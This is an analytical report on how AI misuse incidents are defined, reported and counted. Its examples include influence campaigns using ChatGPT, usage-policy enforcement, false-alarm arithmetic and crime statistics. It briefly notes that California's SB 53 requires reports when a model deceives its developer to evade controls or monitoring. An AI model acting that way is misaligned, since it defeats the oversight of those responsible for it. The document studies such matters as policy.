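Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty under Article 55(1)(c), quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, to document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. A report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The duty applies whether or not a system is high-risk, so it is the EU rule most likely to apply to OpenAI, but it uses the same concept of a serious incident.

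California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models (the most advanced ones) to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Three of the four kinds of incident require harm: death or injury resulting from unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises, and death or injury because a developer lost control of a model. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of property damage, from a single incident.

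The remaining kind of incident does not require anyone to be hurt. A developer must report a model that uses deceptive techniques against the developer to get around its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Legislators were evidently willing to require a report based on conduct alone when the model was the deceiver and the possible result was a catastrophe. None of the four kinds covers a person who uses a model to deceive ten thousand voters.

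New York's RAISE Act uses the same term and follows California's approach closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* by the law firm Wiley. Members of the public will also be able to report incidents. According to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, a report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it was associated with the developer's internal use of a model.

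None of these laws would have required OpenAI to disclose Data Center Bandwagon. Editors know about it because the company chose to publish.

### Near misses in aviation and cybersecurity

Aviation has the longest experience with voluntary reports of things that nearly went wrong. NASA runs the American system, and the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines, promises not to use the reports for enforcement unless they concern an accident or a crime. A pilot who files within ten days can usually also avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation. A pilot who strays below the assigned altitude therefore has a reason to describe exactly how it happened.

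That arrangement works because the person who made the mistake is the best witness to it and does not want to repeat it. Neither is true of an attempt to deceive voters. The sender will not file a report, and the promise would not cover him if he did, because his violation was deliberate. The aviation example supports recording events that cause no harm, but it does not show how to learn about people who intended harm.

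Cybersecurity is a closer match because it also has adversaries. The EU's NIS2 directive, adopted in 2022, requires organisations in important sectors to report significant incidents, with an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. An incident can be significant if it "has caused or is capable of causing" severe disruption or financial loss, so organisations may have to report it before it does any damage. NIS2 also lets organisations voluntarily report *near misses*, which are events that could have compromised data or network services but were "successfully prevented from materialising" or did not materialise for another reason.

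This definition does not distinguish between inside and outside safeguards. A company whose own firewall stops an intruder has had a near miss under NIS2, while the AI Incident Database would normally leave out the equivalent event. The difference makes sense because the intruder will probably try other networks next, and their defenders can use the details of the failed attack right away. Reporting a near miss under NIS2 is also voluntary, and the report comes from the target, who usually has logs. The targets of an influence operation seldom know that they are targets, so the report has to come from whoever supplied the tools or carried the messages.

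### One campaign under every set of rules

The entries below show how the two clearest parts of Data Center Bandwagon would be treated. Those for legal duties assume that each duty is in force and applies to OpenAI.

| Rules | What has to happen | Comments posted on X | Refused insults about Li Ying |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Harm, or near harm that something outside the system prevented | Editors recorded an incident, though the evidence of harm is thin | No near harm, because a built-in safeguard worked |
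| OECD definitions | Harm (incident) or a plausible route to harm (hazard) | Hazard, though the OECD's monitor lists an incident | Hazard at most |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk system leads to a serious harm or a breach of fundamental rights law | No report | No report |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | The same kinds of incident, for the most capable general-purpose models | Probably no report | No report |
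| California, SB 53 | Deaths, injuries or catastrophe, or a model that deceives its developer | No report | No report |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as California, from 1 January 2027 | No report | No report |
| US aviation reporting | Somebody volunteers an account of an unsafe event | Nothing comparable, because the act was deliberate | Nothing comparable |
| NIS2, voluntary reports | An event could have compromised data or network services | No, because X's systems kept working | No, though a blocked hacking attempt would count |

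The comments on X count as an incident, a hazard or neither, depending on which rules the reader applies. Much of this disagreement is harmless, since a regulator worried about mass casualties doesn't need to record cartoons about electricity bills. The disagreement in the top two rows is a problem because the published facts support one category, but the people or software that classified the cases chose another.

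### A record with separate fields

Both the database and the OECD make one label do several jobs. "Incident" has to convey that somebody did something, that it got past the planning stage and that it hurt someone. An editor who is sure of the first two and ignorant of the last has no honest choice. The remedy is to ask for each separately:

| Field | What the editor enters | Data Center Bandwagon |
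|---|---|---|
| Conduct | What people did, what the AI system contributed, and the facts that point to intent | Operators prompting in Chinese had ChatGPT write comments in the voices of Americans, and hid who they were |
| Stage reached | Prepared, blocked (and by whom) or deployed, with a separate line for each part | Comments and images: deployed on X. Insults about Li Ying: refused by ChatGPT, and unknown whether the operators got them elsewhere. Facebook personas: planned, and unknown whether anyone created them |
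| Outcome status | Harm shown, near harm, none found, not investigated or unmeasurable, with a separate line for each possible harm | Spread beyond the operators' accounts: none found. Effect on opinion: not investigated |
| Evidence | Who supplied each fact, what interest they have in it, and what outsiders can check | OpenAI, from its own logs and public posts. It needs data centres and was itself a target of the related campaign. Outsiders can check the posts but not the logs |

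The effect on national opinion was surely close to nothing, but the second line of the outcome entry is cautious because neither OpenAI nor anyone else has reported how many people saw the posts. X holds those figures for each post. The posts can't have persuaded more people than saw them, so it is premature to call the effect "unmeasurable" until somebody has looked up the number of viewers.

For the false polling date, the editor would record that someone sent ten thousand texts with the wrong day, that the stage was "deployed", and that any effect on turnout smaller than about 200 lost votes could not be measured. If the county logged forty hours of staff time answering worried callers, the editor would enter that on a separate line marked "harm shown".

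Editors should list people as *harmed* only if the outcome status is "harm shown", and otherwise list them as *targeted*. This rule would have prevented most of the problems in the record of Incident 1580, which could have listed the general public of the United States as a target of the operators without claiming they were harmed. A later editor can then move a name from one list to the other without rewriting the account of what happened.

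### The case for leaving attempts out

Some people would say that a database of harms should contain only harms, and that better fields just make it easier to fill the database with trivia. Editors need time to check a source, find a date and tag the parties, and Atherton and McGregor name editors' capacity as one of the limits on what the database covers. Time spent on cartoons that nobody shared leaves less time for cases like that of a patient whom a hospital's software misdiagnosed. Readers also have to pick the serious cases out from among the others.

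This is a good argument against recording every refused prompt, most of which the database's rules already exclude, but a weaker one against recording deployed campaigns. Atherton and McGregor allow editors to treat a campaign as one incident and tell them not to create a record for every post, so Data Center Bandwagon and Tech and Tariffs share a single entry. A sensible policy would record deployed attempts by campaign, and blocked ones only when they reveal a method that other defenders have not seen. Whoever compiles a total can then decide whether to include these entries.

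The dependence on developers is harder to fix. The guide advises editors to consider whether a source is the alleged developer or the harmed party, and in Incident 1580 OpenAI appears as both. The company would also benefit if opposition to data centres looked foreign. There is no sign that it exaggerated, and a company that wanted to would probably not have volunteered that the campaign failed. But outsiders cannot inspect the prompts or know what OpenAI saw and chose not to publish.

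Which attempts enter the database also depends on the tools people use. OpenAI remarked on the irony that the operators had used an American model to attack American AI, since the Chinese strategy it had described earlier in the year emphasised locally run Chinese models with open weights, which anyone can download. An operator who follows that strategy leaves no prompts on any developer's servers, so editors will learn mostly about attempts made with hosted chatbots whose owners look for misuse and publish what they find. People can still learn about methods from the records, but the records are weak evidence of which models attackers prefer.

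An attempt also requires intent. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to leave their own interpretation of intent out of descriptions. They also warn that an account's origin, language or themes do not by themselves establish state control. An editor who writes "attempt" is making the kind of judgement that took a jury days in Douglass Mackey's trial over fake voting instructions. In Data Center Bandwagon, the operators posed as American mothers and clerks, which shows that they intended to deceive readers about who was speaking. Their further aim is less clear. They may have wanted to slow the building of data centres, or to show a provincial client a busy-looking work report. An editor can record the pose as a fact and attribute any claim about the further aim to the source, keeping the source's "likely".

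The most serious objection is that the record itself can hurt people. *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026) describes a case in Box Elder County, Utah, where hundreds of people protested against a planned 40,000-acre data centre. Kevin O'Leary, a television personality and the project's lead investor, then claimed to have "irrefutable" evidence that the organisers were proxies for the Chinese government. He later said that he had no evidence, and he now faces a defamation lawsuit. Richards argues that the tactic appeals because tying dissent to foreign influence makes it easier to dismiss.

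The next person to make such a claim could cite Incident 1580, which lists communities debating data centres as victims of a Chinese operation. If the database left the campaign out, that person could still cite newspapers or OpenAI. The company republished the case on a separate page, *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026), which describes the operators' methods at length but omits the finding that the campaign did not spread. Someone who reads only that page learns that Chinese operators posed as Americans to criticise data centres, but not that hardly anyone noticed. A database record with a separate field for the outcome would show that fact next to the accusation.

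## Enforcing a developer's usage policy before any result is known

OpenAI banned the accounts behind Data Center Bandwagon even though it found no evidence that the campaign had meaningfully spread. An editor can mark the outcome "not investigated" and return to it in a year, but a developer who waits to learn what a campaign achieved leaves the operators with their tools. If the effect can't be measured, they could keep those tools indefinitely.

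### What the policies forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version that took effect on 20 November, prohibit "any use for" purposes that include "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" and "foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities". Demobilization presumably means getting people not to vote. A user who asks ChatGPT for a notice with a false polling date breaks these rules before sending it to anyone, because the rules concern the purpose of the use. A lie that fools nobody still counts. OpenAI introduces the list by forbidding the use of its services to "manipulate or deceive people", and although "deceive" ordinarily implies that someone believed the lie, the list itself covers purposes.

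Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which covers the company's Claude models, prohibits content "designed to suppress voter turnout" through deception or intimidation, content that falsely appears to come from an election authority, and fake personas run "in order to mislead people about their origin". The fraud clause covers anyone who generates content for scams or phishing, whether or not a victim pays. None of these clauses uses the word "harm", which appears in the policy's opening explanation of its aim, to keep people from using Claude to "create or contribute to real-world harm".

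One clause in Anthropic's usage policy bans "false or misleading information" about voting procedures, with no mention of intent. A campaign volunteer who misreads the calendar and has Claude write reminders for the wrong day has not attempted misuse, but has broken this rule as written. Applying the rule to such mistakes is tolerable if the volunteer gets a correction, but hard to defend if the volunteer loses the account.

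OpenAI's campaigning rule goes further still, because it also covers truthful messages. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* bars anyone from using its services to produce messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Segmented messages break the rule "even if a human reviews them before they are sent". OpenAI's reason is that the public and governments need more time to adapt to AI. Anthropic once banned all political campaigning and lobbying, as its *Preparing for global elections in 2024* describes. In 2025 it replaced its blanket bans with narrower limits on deceptive or disruptive uses, according to Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks*. A council candidate who wants two hundred truthful versions of a leaflet may therefore break OpenAI's rules but not Anthropic's.

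OpenAI's changelog records a move to "an outcomes-based approach" in October 2022. In the same entry, OpenAI lets software developers launch apps without waiting for its approval, so the phrase probably meant judging apps by what they do. OpenAI is unlikely to have meant that it would wait until somebody got hurt before enforcing its policy.

### Ten false alarms for every real attempt

Under a conduct-based rule, the developer doesn't have to prove harm but still has to find the conduct. Suppose software scans 10 million conversations, 1,000 of which are real attempts at misuse. It catches 99 percent of those attempts and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the other conversations.

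- Real attempts flagged: 1,000 × 0.99 = 990
- Innocent conversations flagged: 9,999,000 × 0.001 = 9,999
- Share of flags that are real: 990 / (990 + 9,999) = 9 percent

Although these invented numbers favor the software, about ten of every eleven flags are wrong. The software is 990 times as likely to flag a real attempt as an innocent conversation, but innocent conversations outnumber real attempts by about 10,000 to one.

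No developer knows the figure of 1,000. If there were 10,000 real attempts, half the flags would be correct. Reviewers can check a sample of flags and learn how many are real, but that does not tell them how many attempts the software missed, so they cannot confirm the 99 percent either. (This also makes published takedown counts a poor guide to how much misuse there is.)

One remedy is to scan only the conversations where attempts are likely. Anthropic found that election-related activity made up less than 0.5 percent of the use of its products in 2024, and just over 1 percent in the weeks before the US election. If half a percent of the 10 million conversations concern elections, and these include all 1,000 attempts, then software that scans only those 50,000 conversations raises 49 false alarms, and 95 percent of the conversations it flags are real attempts.

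That result depends on the software making mistakes at the same rate on every subject, which it almost certainly would not. A teacher's request for an example of a misleading election text looks more like voter suppression than a request for a soup recipe does. If all 9,999 false alarms came from election conversations, ignoring the other 9.95 million conversations would not remove any of them.

A second check helps more, provided it uses different evidence. Suppose a human reviewer confirms 99 percent of the real flags and wrongly confirms one in 200 of the innocent ones. About 980 real attempts and 50 innocent conversations remain, so 95 percent of the confirmed flags are real. But a reviewer who only rereads the flagged text will tend to make the same mistakes as the software. The account's history, its links to other accounts and the appearance of the text in public under a false name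 are better evidence, because an innocent user is unlikely to look suspicious on those as well.

How sure the developer needs to be depends on what each mistake costs. If *p* is the chance that a flag is real, *B* the harm that a ban would prevent and *C* the cost of wrongly banning someone, a ban makes sense when

p × B > (1 − p) × C

When *p* is 9 percent, a ban makes sense only if stopping one attempt does more than ten times as much good as a wrongful ban does harm. After the second check, a ban makes sense even if a wrongful one is nearly twenty times as bad as the attempt. When an attempt's effect can't be measured, *B* is a guess about what the attempt could plausibly have done. A developer can do little about that, but can improve *p* by gathering better evidence.

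### From refusal to referral

If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn a user or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access. OpenAI may withhold access "where we reasonably believe it necessary" to protect its service, its users or anyone else. Under these terms, the same suspicion could lead to a warning or a permanent ban. The evidence in this table is a proposed basis for choosing between them.

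| Response | Evidence it should need | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The request, read in context | The user rewrites it or goes elsewhere |
| Warning or limit | A request with no likely innocent reading, or several reworded after refusals | Annoyance, and perhaps lawful work that the user gives up |
| Ban | A pattern that a person has reviewed, with some evidence beyond the flagged text | The user loses the tool, possibly when it matters most |
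| Sharing with other firms | Accounts or content that the other firm can check against its own data | One error leads to several bans |
| Referral to authorities | Signs of a specific crime or an imminent danger, which a person has reviewed | An innocent person faces an investigation |

Anthropic tells users that being blocked does not by itself indicate a violation, which is the right approach if most flags are false. But both companies forbid users to circumvent safeguards, so someone who rewords a refused request twenty times can break that rule without ever obtaining the notice.

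Warnings suit people who may not know the rules, such as the council candidate with the leaflets. In 2024 Anthropic described warning users first and suspending them in extreme cases. Warning a covert operator mostly helps the operator, who then knows to open new accounts.

OpenAI does not allow access to ChatGPT from Russia, so it can ban operators there who connect through a VPN (software that hides a user's location) without having to prove deception. It could ban a student in Moscow doing homework on the same ground, so a ban based on location alone is not evidence of misuse.

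Sharing information about misuse works best when the second firm investigates for itself. Otherwise, the second firm may ban an account only because the first did, and the first may then cite that ban as proof that it was right. *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, by Jessica Brandt, describes how Meta disrupted activity on Facebook and Instagram related to the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community, after reviewing information from OpenAI, which banned the institute's promoters in August 2026. Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, wants AI developers to publish regular threat reports, as social media companies do. Such reports can also help competitors. In 2025 OpenAI linked an operation that Anthropic had exposed to an actor that OpenAI had disrupted a year earlier under the name "A2Z".

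Both companies promise to report child sexual abuse material to outside bodies but make no such promise in their election clauses. OpenAI shared information with the relevant authorities about the two operations it exposed in October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Reporting a foreign operation with many linked accounts is much easier to defend than handing over the chat log of a single user with one refused request, because that request would probably not amount to a criminal attempt under any of the courts' tests.

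A developer can often warn the target without accusing the user. To publish a correction, the county election office needs the wording of the false notice but not the name on the account. Sending only the wording requires much less certainty about the user and helps most before election day.

### Satirists, researchers and campaigners

Anthropic's ban on impersonation exempts "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction". Satirists normally add the disclosure when they publish, after the developer has seen the request. A fake campaign poster looks the same in the chat window whether or not the user intends to label it parody. People disagreed about whether Douglass Mackey's fake voting advertisements were a joke even at his trial, where his posts and private messages were in evidence.

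Researchers may look worse than satirists, because their work sometimes requires real deception. Velez and colleagues built a chatbot that quietly argued against its users' views. It was a legitimate experiment, but anyone who saw only the chatbot's instructions would have taken it for covert propaganda. OpenAI prohibits "unsolicited safety testing" and grants exceptions to approved partners case by case. Anthropic runs programmes that adjust its safeguards for verified users, but the two it names are for cybersecurity and the life sciences, so a political scientist who studies election lies has a less obvious route to permission.

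The breadth of the rule is a bigger problem for campaigners than the quality of the detection. OpenAI lets a campaign use ChatGPT for internal memos, research, slogans and speeches that a person will deliver. Using it to turn one of those speeches into five hundred tailored emails breaks the rule, even if every word is true. This makes the rule easier to enforce, because a reviewer need not decide what is true or what the user intended. But it probably burdens small campaigns most, since large ones can pay copywriters.

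OpenAI lets users appeal, which is useful because they often have evidence that the developer lacks, such as the published cartoon with its label or a university's ethics approval. Operators can appeal too, though, and explaining exactly how the developer caught them would help them hide better next time. A reasonable compromise is to tell the user which rule and which conversations led to the ban but keep the detection methods private.

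Appeals also take time, and a campaigner who loses an account on the Thursday before an election and gets it back ten days later gains little from winning the appeal. In doubtful cases, a developer can block only mass political messages during the review, so the campaigner can still use the account for everything else. When the evidence already shows a network of fake personas, the developer should close all the accounts at once, because a gradual response gives the operators time to save their work and move elsewhere.

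### How far a campaign spread

Even after banning a campaign's accounts, a developer may want to know how far the campaign got, because knowing this helps investigators decide what to look at next and whether to alert the public. OpenAI uses Nimmo's Breakout Scale to assess a campaign's spread. Investigators first find the *insertion points*, where the operators planted their content, then look for *breakout moments*, when people outside the operation carry the content to a new audience.

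| Category | How far the content gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, no breakout | A Polish network that posted 15,000 tweets within minutes in 2017 and went quiet within hours |
| Two | One platform with breakout, or several without | "Spamouflage Dragon", hundreds of pro-Chinese accounts that reacted mainly to one another |
| Three | Breakout on several platforms | The "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory, before the press covered it |
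| Four | Mainstream media | An Iranian operation's false story about the World Cup in Qatar, which Reuters briefly reported |
| Five | Prominent people or organisations | WikiLeaks offering to host emails that Russian military intelligence had stolen from the US Democratic Party |
| Six | A policy response, other concrete action or a call to violence | The resignation of the party's chair after the emails came out |

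A rating describes an operation at one moment, so it can later rise or fall. Nimmo noted that operations rarely stay in Category Three, because a story that spreads across several platforms usually attracts journalists. He therefore thought quick exposure mattered most at that point.

OpenAI's bans are largely independent of its ratings. In June 2026 OpenAI put Tech and Tariffs, the sister campaign of Data Center Bandwagon, in Category One, and in October it put a Russian operation in Category Five. It banned the accounts in both cases.

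### Three Russian operations

The first of the three shows how a rating can be wrong. "Stop News" was a network of websites that posed as news outlets in Africa and the UK, apparently run by a marketing company in Russia. OpenAI rated the network Category Three when it first exposed it in October 2024, largely because several British websites seemed to have "information partnerships" with it. OpenAI noted then that the partnerships appeared on the partners' own sites and that it was unclear how they had come about. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, and open-source researchers later found that the partnerships were probably fictitious. The operators had used technical flaws to add pages to the sites without the administrators' knowledge.

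OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) revised the rating to Category Two and reported that the operators had returned. Their main X account had 172 followers, and no post had more than four retweets. A YouTube channel had about 255,000 views across 50 videos, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had re-shared the videos or that the media had cited them. Views can therefore be relatively high even when breakout is low.

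OpenAI did not need to reconsider the 2024 ban when it changed the rating, because the news outlets were fake whether or not the partnerships were real. If the policy had required a certain level of impact, the company would have had to ask whether it had banned the operators on false grounds.

The International Burke Institute, at the lower end of Category Three, had built more and spread about as little. Its website listed at least three current or former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, none of whom had heard of the institute. According to Meta, the operators also tried to place fake papers by invented authors on real academic hosting sites. The website was still publishing when Brandt wrote about it, a week after OpenAI announced that it had banned the operators' ChatGPT accounts. ChatGPT had not written the site's articles.

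OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, described "Dark Clark", a Russian operation aimed at Latin America. The operation was named after Mia Clark, a persona its operators used to run a research centre. The centre's employees in Latin America apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Dark Clark was the first Category Five operation OpenAI had disrupted. Few of the campaigns OpenAI tracks rise above Category One or Two, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026).

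The same report covers "Bogus Bylines", an Iranian operation that placed nearly 100 articles under seven invented journalists' names in about a dozen outlets. OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the operation's social media comments Category Two. Rating them separately is sensible, because a single Category Four rating would have attributed the articles' success to the comments as well.

### Checking the operators' own claims

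Dark Clark's operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior, and many of those reports described successes, which the operators had reason to exaggerate. OpenAI warned that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and that their claims "cannot be taken at face value".

In the Peruvian case, the operators claimed that in May 2026 they had emailed schools, posing as Lima's regional education office, and told them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom Moscow uses to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state. They said some schools had complied and sent back photographs. Lautman (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that OpenAI found the resulting stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, one of which included a reaction from a Polish member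 of the European Parliament.

The politician's reaction is the clearest match for Category Five. One could argue for Category Six, since a school that holds an event because of a forged email has taken concrete action. But the evidence for the events is weaker than the evidence for the press coverage, because the photographs come from the operators' own account. The effect is at least measurable, since somebody could telephone the schools.

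Elsewhere, the evidence of impact came from people trying to stop the lies. Lupa Media, a fact-checking outlet, debunked a TikTok video that falsely accused Ecuador's government of recruiting its citizens to fight for Ukraine. In Bolivia, during anti-government protests in May, the operators released a fake recording of a water company employee claiming that the government was about to cut off La Paz's water. The government denied it, which shows that officials had heard the story and thought it worth answering, but not how many people believed it.

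Stop News shows how this kind of checking can fail. Its partnerships appeared on other people's websites and looked like independent confirmation, but its operators had put them there. Newspaper articles have a similar weakness. Lautman describes an investigation by the journalism group Forbidden Stories and its partners, which found that Politology, a successor to the late Yevgeny Prigozhin's influence network, paid local media to publish stories. OpenAI saw possible links between Politology and Dark Clark but could not establish that they were the same organisation. An official denial or a politician's comment is harder to buy than an article in a small newspaper, so it deserves more weight.

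Investigators also have to ask whether the operators caused the events they claim credit for. Dark Clark's operators claimed credit for a false story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. Others had already linked that story to Politology, so the claim was either false or a sign that the two groups were the same. A prompt to draft a fake document, sent before the document appears in public, is much better evidence of responsibility than a report that boasts about it afterwards.

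### What AI contributed

SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that measuring what a campaign changed requires a counterfactual. To isolate AI's contribution, investigators would need a second counterfactual in which the same people ran the same campaign without AI. They couldn't observe that even if they knew who read every post.

Investigators can still sort a campaign's output by who or what produced it. In the Burke Institute case, ChatGPT wrote the little-viewed promotional posts and the posts for one of the better-followed Telegram channels, and made logos for about a dozen. A logo shouldn't be credited with a channel's whole audience, but the number of people who saw the posts is an upper limit on the posts' direct reach, though not an estimate of what difference the AI made.

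For most of the Dark Clark campaign, the upper limit is low. The research centre published more than 60 articles, much of it original work by its employees, and in most cases OpenAI did not see the operators using its models to create campaign content. The exceptions included fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online, according to Antoniuk (2026) in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. A competent forger could have written them without help. OpenAI thought both October operations worked much like elaborate campaigns from before generative AI, with ChatGPT saving the operators some effort.

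AI probably mattered more to the Iranian articles. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that it helped the operators write prose authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish (Bot Mutiny). Editors reject clumsy English, so without AI some of those articles might never have appeared. The comments, which the operators generated in batches, had few views or replies. This fits what Nimmo, by then an investigator at OpenAI, told NPR in 2024: AI helps operators produce and translate more content but does not solve their main problem, getting it in front of people in a credible way (Michigan Public, 2024).

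OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) reported that its services had brought the operators "no significant audience increase". OpenAI has an interest in this conclusion, since it does not want its product blamed for a successful propaganda campaign. The conclusion may well be true, but outsiders cannot see the prompts, and OpenAI does not know how the campaigns would have gone without its services. It also sees only part of the AI that operators use. For example, the newsreader in the Stop News videos came from another company's model, which OpenAI could not identify.

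A ban can be reasonable even when AI contributed little. The Dark Clark operators' work reports deceived none of their targets, but a developer has no duty to help write reports for people who forge letters to schools. The ban did have a drawback, because the reports were OpenAI's best source of information about the operation. Watching for a few more weeks might have exposed more of it, but would also have given the operators more time to forge things with ChatGPT's help.

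## Adding attempts into totals

Developers publish how many accounts or operations they have banned, and incident databases publish how many cases they contain. Eventually a reporter or legislator adds such figures together, and the total depends mostly on how that person counts attempts.

Suppose a developer records 1,000 attempts to misuse its chatbot in a year. It blocked 900 of them, 90 reached their targets with unmeasurable effects, and 10 did documented harm, such as a company wiring money to a fraudster. The developer could report 1,000 attempts, 10 harms, or an expected-harm sum, which counts each documented harm as one and each of the 90 as the probability that it harmed anybody. If that probability is between 0.1 and 5 percent, the 90 add between 0.09 and 4.5 to the 10 documented harms.

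The next year, the same people try the same things, but the developer's staff read twice as many refused requests and so recognise 1,800 blocked attempts instead of 900.

| Figure | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| All recorded attempts | 1,000 | 1,900 |
| Documented harms | 10 | 10 |
| Expected-harm sum | 10.09 to 14.5 | 10.09 to 14.5 |
| Share of recorded attempts blocked | 90% | 95% |

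Although neither the misuse nor the chatbot had changed, a newspaper could truthfully report that recorded attempts had nearly doubled, and the developer could truthfully announce that it now blocked 95 percent of them.

The figure of 10 is a safe minimum, but as an estimate it treats all 90 unmeasurable attempts as harmless. The expected-harm sum avoids this and is unaffected by the extra reviewing. Its weakness is that it uses the probability that an attempt harms anybody, which can be over 99 percent for a text sent to ten thousand people even when each of them faces only a small risk. If all 90 attempts were like that, the total would be about 99.

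Blocked attempts also complicate the sum, because some people refused by one chatbot will go to another. If 1 in 1,000 of them went on to do harm, the 900 blocked attempts would add 0.9 to the sum, ten times as much as the 90 add at the low end. In the second year they would add 1.8, so the sum would also rise with the amount of reviewing. An expected-harm sum makes sense only when the probability of harm can be estimated from past cases, as it might be for fake invoices.

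### How police count attempts

Police forces have dealt with attempts in their statistics for much longer. Under the FBI's *2025.0 National Incident-Based Reporting System User Manual* (2025), American police mark each offence in an incident as attempted, completed or unfounded, so readers can separate attempted burglaries from completed ones.

Murder is an exception. American police report an attempted murder as an aggravated assault, and they code every assault as completed. Lewis's Dum, who shot at his enemy and missed, would therefore enter the figures as someone who had completed a crime. In England and Wales, attempted murder has its own class, according to the Home Office's *Crime Recording Rules for Front line Officers and Staff* (2025). Attempted burglary has its own codes there too, but police record attempted rape in the same classes as rape, so a reader cannot tell from the total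 for rape how many were attempts. Anyone who wants a national total for attempted crime in either country would have to check how police treat attempts in each class.

Under another FBI rule, if an offender attempts the same offence several times in one incident and completes it once, police treat all the instances as completed. Applying that rule to a campaign that fooled one target and failed with fifty others would mean counting the fifty failures as completed.

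The FBI handles unknown results in three different ways. For property crimes, one field separates "none" from "unknown", so an arson in which nothing burned is recorded differently from one where police do not know whether anything burned. A record of AI misuse needs this distinction. For the value of property, police enter an unknown amount as one dollar. If a city had 1,000 thefts of $500 goods and police did not know the value in 200 cases, the recorded total would be $400,200 and the average about $400. A reader who knows the code can remove the 200 cases and recover the right average. For the number of vehicles stolen, police enter "unknown" as 00, which a careless reader will count as zero.

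### When a scam letter becomes a crime

Totals depend on the unit of counting as well as the label. The English rules generally require one crime to be recorded per victim, or one per offender or group of offenders when there is no obvious victim. Ten thousand false texts from one sender could therefore be ten thousand crimes or one, depending on whether the recipients count as victims.

In counting fraud, the Home Office (2023) does not generally treat people who receive a scam in a mass mailing as victims. If someone reports a letter they ignored, the police record an "information report" instead of a crime. Recipients become victims if they act on the letter. If someone rings the number in a fake lottery letter and hangs up on hearing the demand for money, that counts as one crime, although she lost nothing. Suppose a fraudster uses a chatbot to write ten thousand such letters, forty people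 ring and five pay. If all ten thousand recipients report it, the police figures show forty crimes and 9,960 information reports. The crime figure is a useful measure of how many people engaged with the scam, but it does not measure attempts or losses.

Even this rule gives some odd results. In the section on dating scams, if a woman chats with a fraudster for months and then refuses to send money, her case is recorded only as an information report, although she was deceived for much longer than the woman who rang the lottery number. The Home Office has updated its fraud rules since 2023, so these examples may have changed.

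Under another of the 2023 rules, police do not count a conspiracy to defraud in addition to the fraud itself. This rule would also work well for AI misuse. If a developer records an operator planning a campaign and a database records the campaign, anyone combining the two records should count them as one case.

### Prevented fraud

Banks publish a total for failed attempts. In 2025, British banks prevented £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud, in which a criminal makes a payment without the account holder's permission, according to News in the Channel's *Security Experts Warn Rising Risk of AI-Powered Voice Fraud*. Criminals stole £703.4 million this way, according to FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms*. Banks stopped 1.68 / (1.68 + 0.70), or about 70 percent, of the unauthorised fraud they knew about. When UK Finance, the banks' trade body, released its first-half figures,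 it described the share stopped as "70p in every £1 attempted", according to FF News' *Over £600 Million Stolen by Fraudsters in First Half of 2025*.

Banks can add attempted fraud into a total because a declined payment has a known amount, such as £500, but there is no comparable count of votes for a refused request for a false voting notice.

The 70 percent figure also leaves out *authorised push payment* fraud, in which the criminal persuades the victim to send the money. Losses from this fraud rose 19 percent to £576.4 million in 2025, while unauthorised losses fell 5 percent. A clerk who wires money because a cloned voice told him to has authorised the payment, so the ratio excludes the scams where generative AI probably helps most. It supports the claim that banks stopped most of the unauthorised fraud they noticed, but not that they stopped 70 percent of all fraud.

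Counting cases requires similar care. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) counts defrauded cards and accounts, so a thief who uses two of one person's cards adds two cases.

### How an unknown effect becomes a score

Counts of AI incidents follow fewer rules. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to compare the safety of companies or systems by number of incidents unless they can show how much people used each one and explain what the database misses. A developer with 1,000 recorded attempts in 10 million conversations would have a rate of 1 in 10,000, while one with 300 attempts in 1 million conversations would have a rate three times as high. These rates still don't correct for how hard each developer looked for attempts.

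The database's totals can change for reasons unrelated to AI. If editors find that two entries refer to the same company and merge them, the company's count goes up without any new incident. Editors may also keep one record for a campaign and another for a notable event within it. This helps people who search the database, but anyone who adds up the records will count that event twice.

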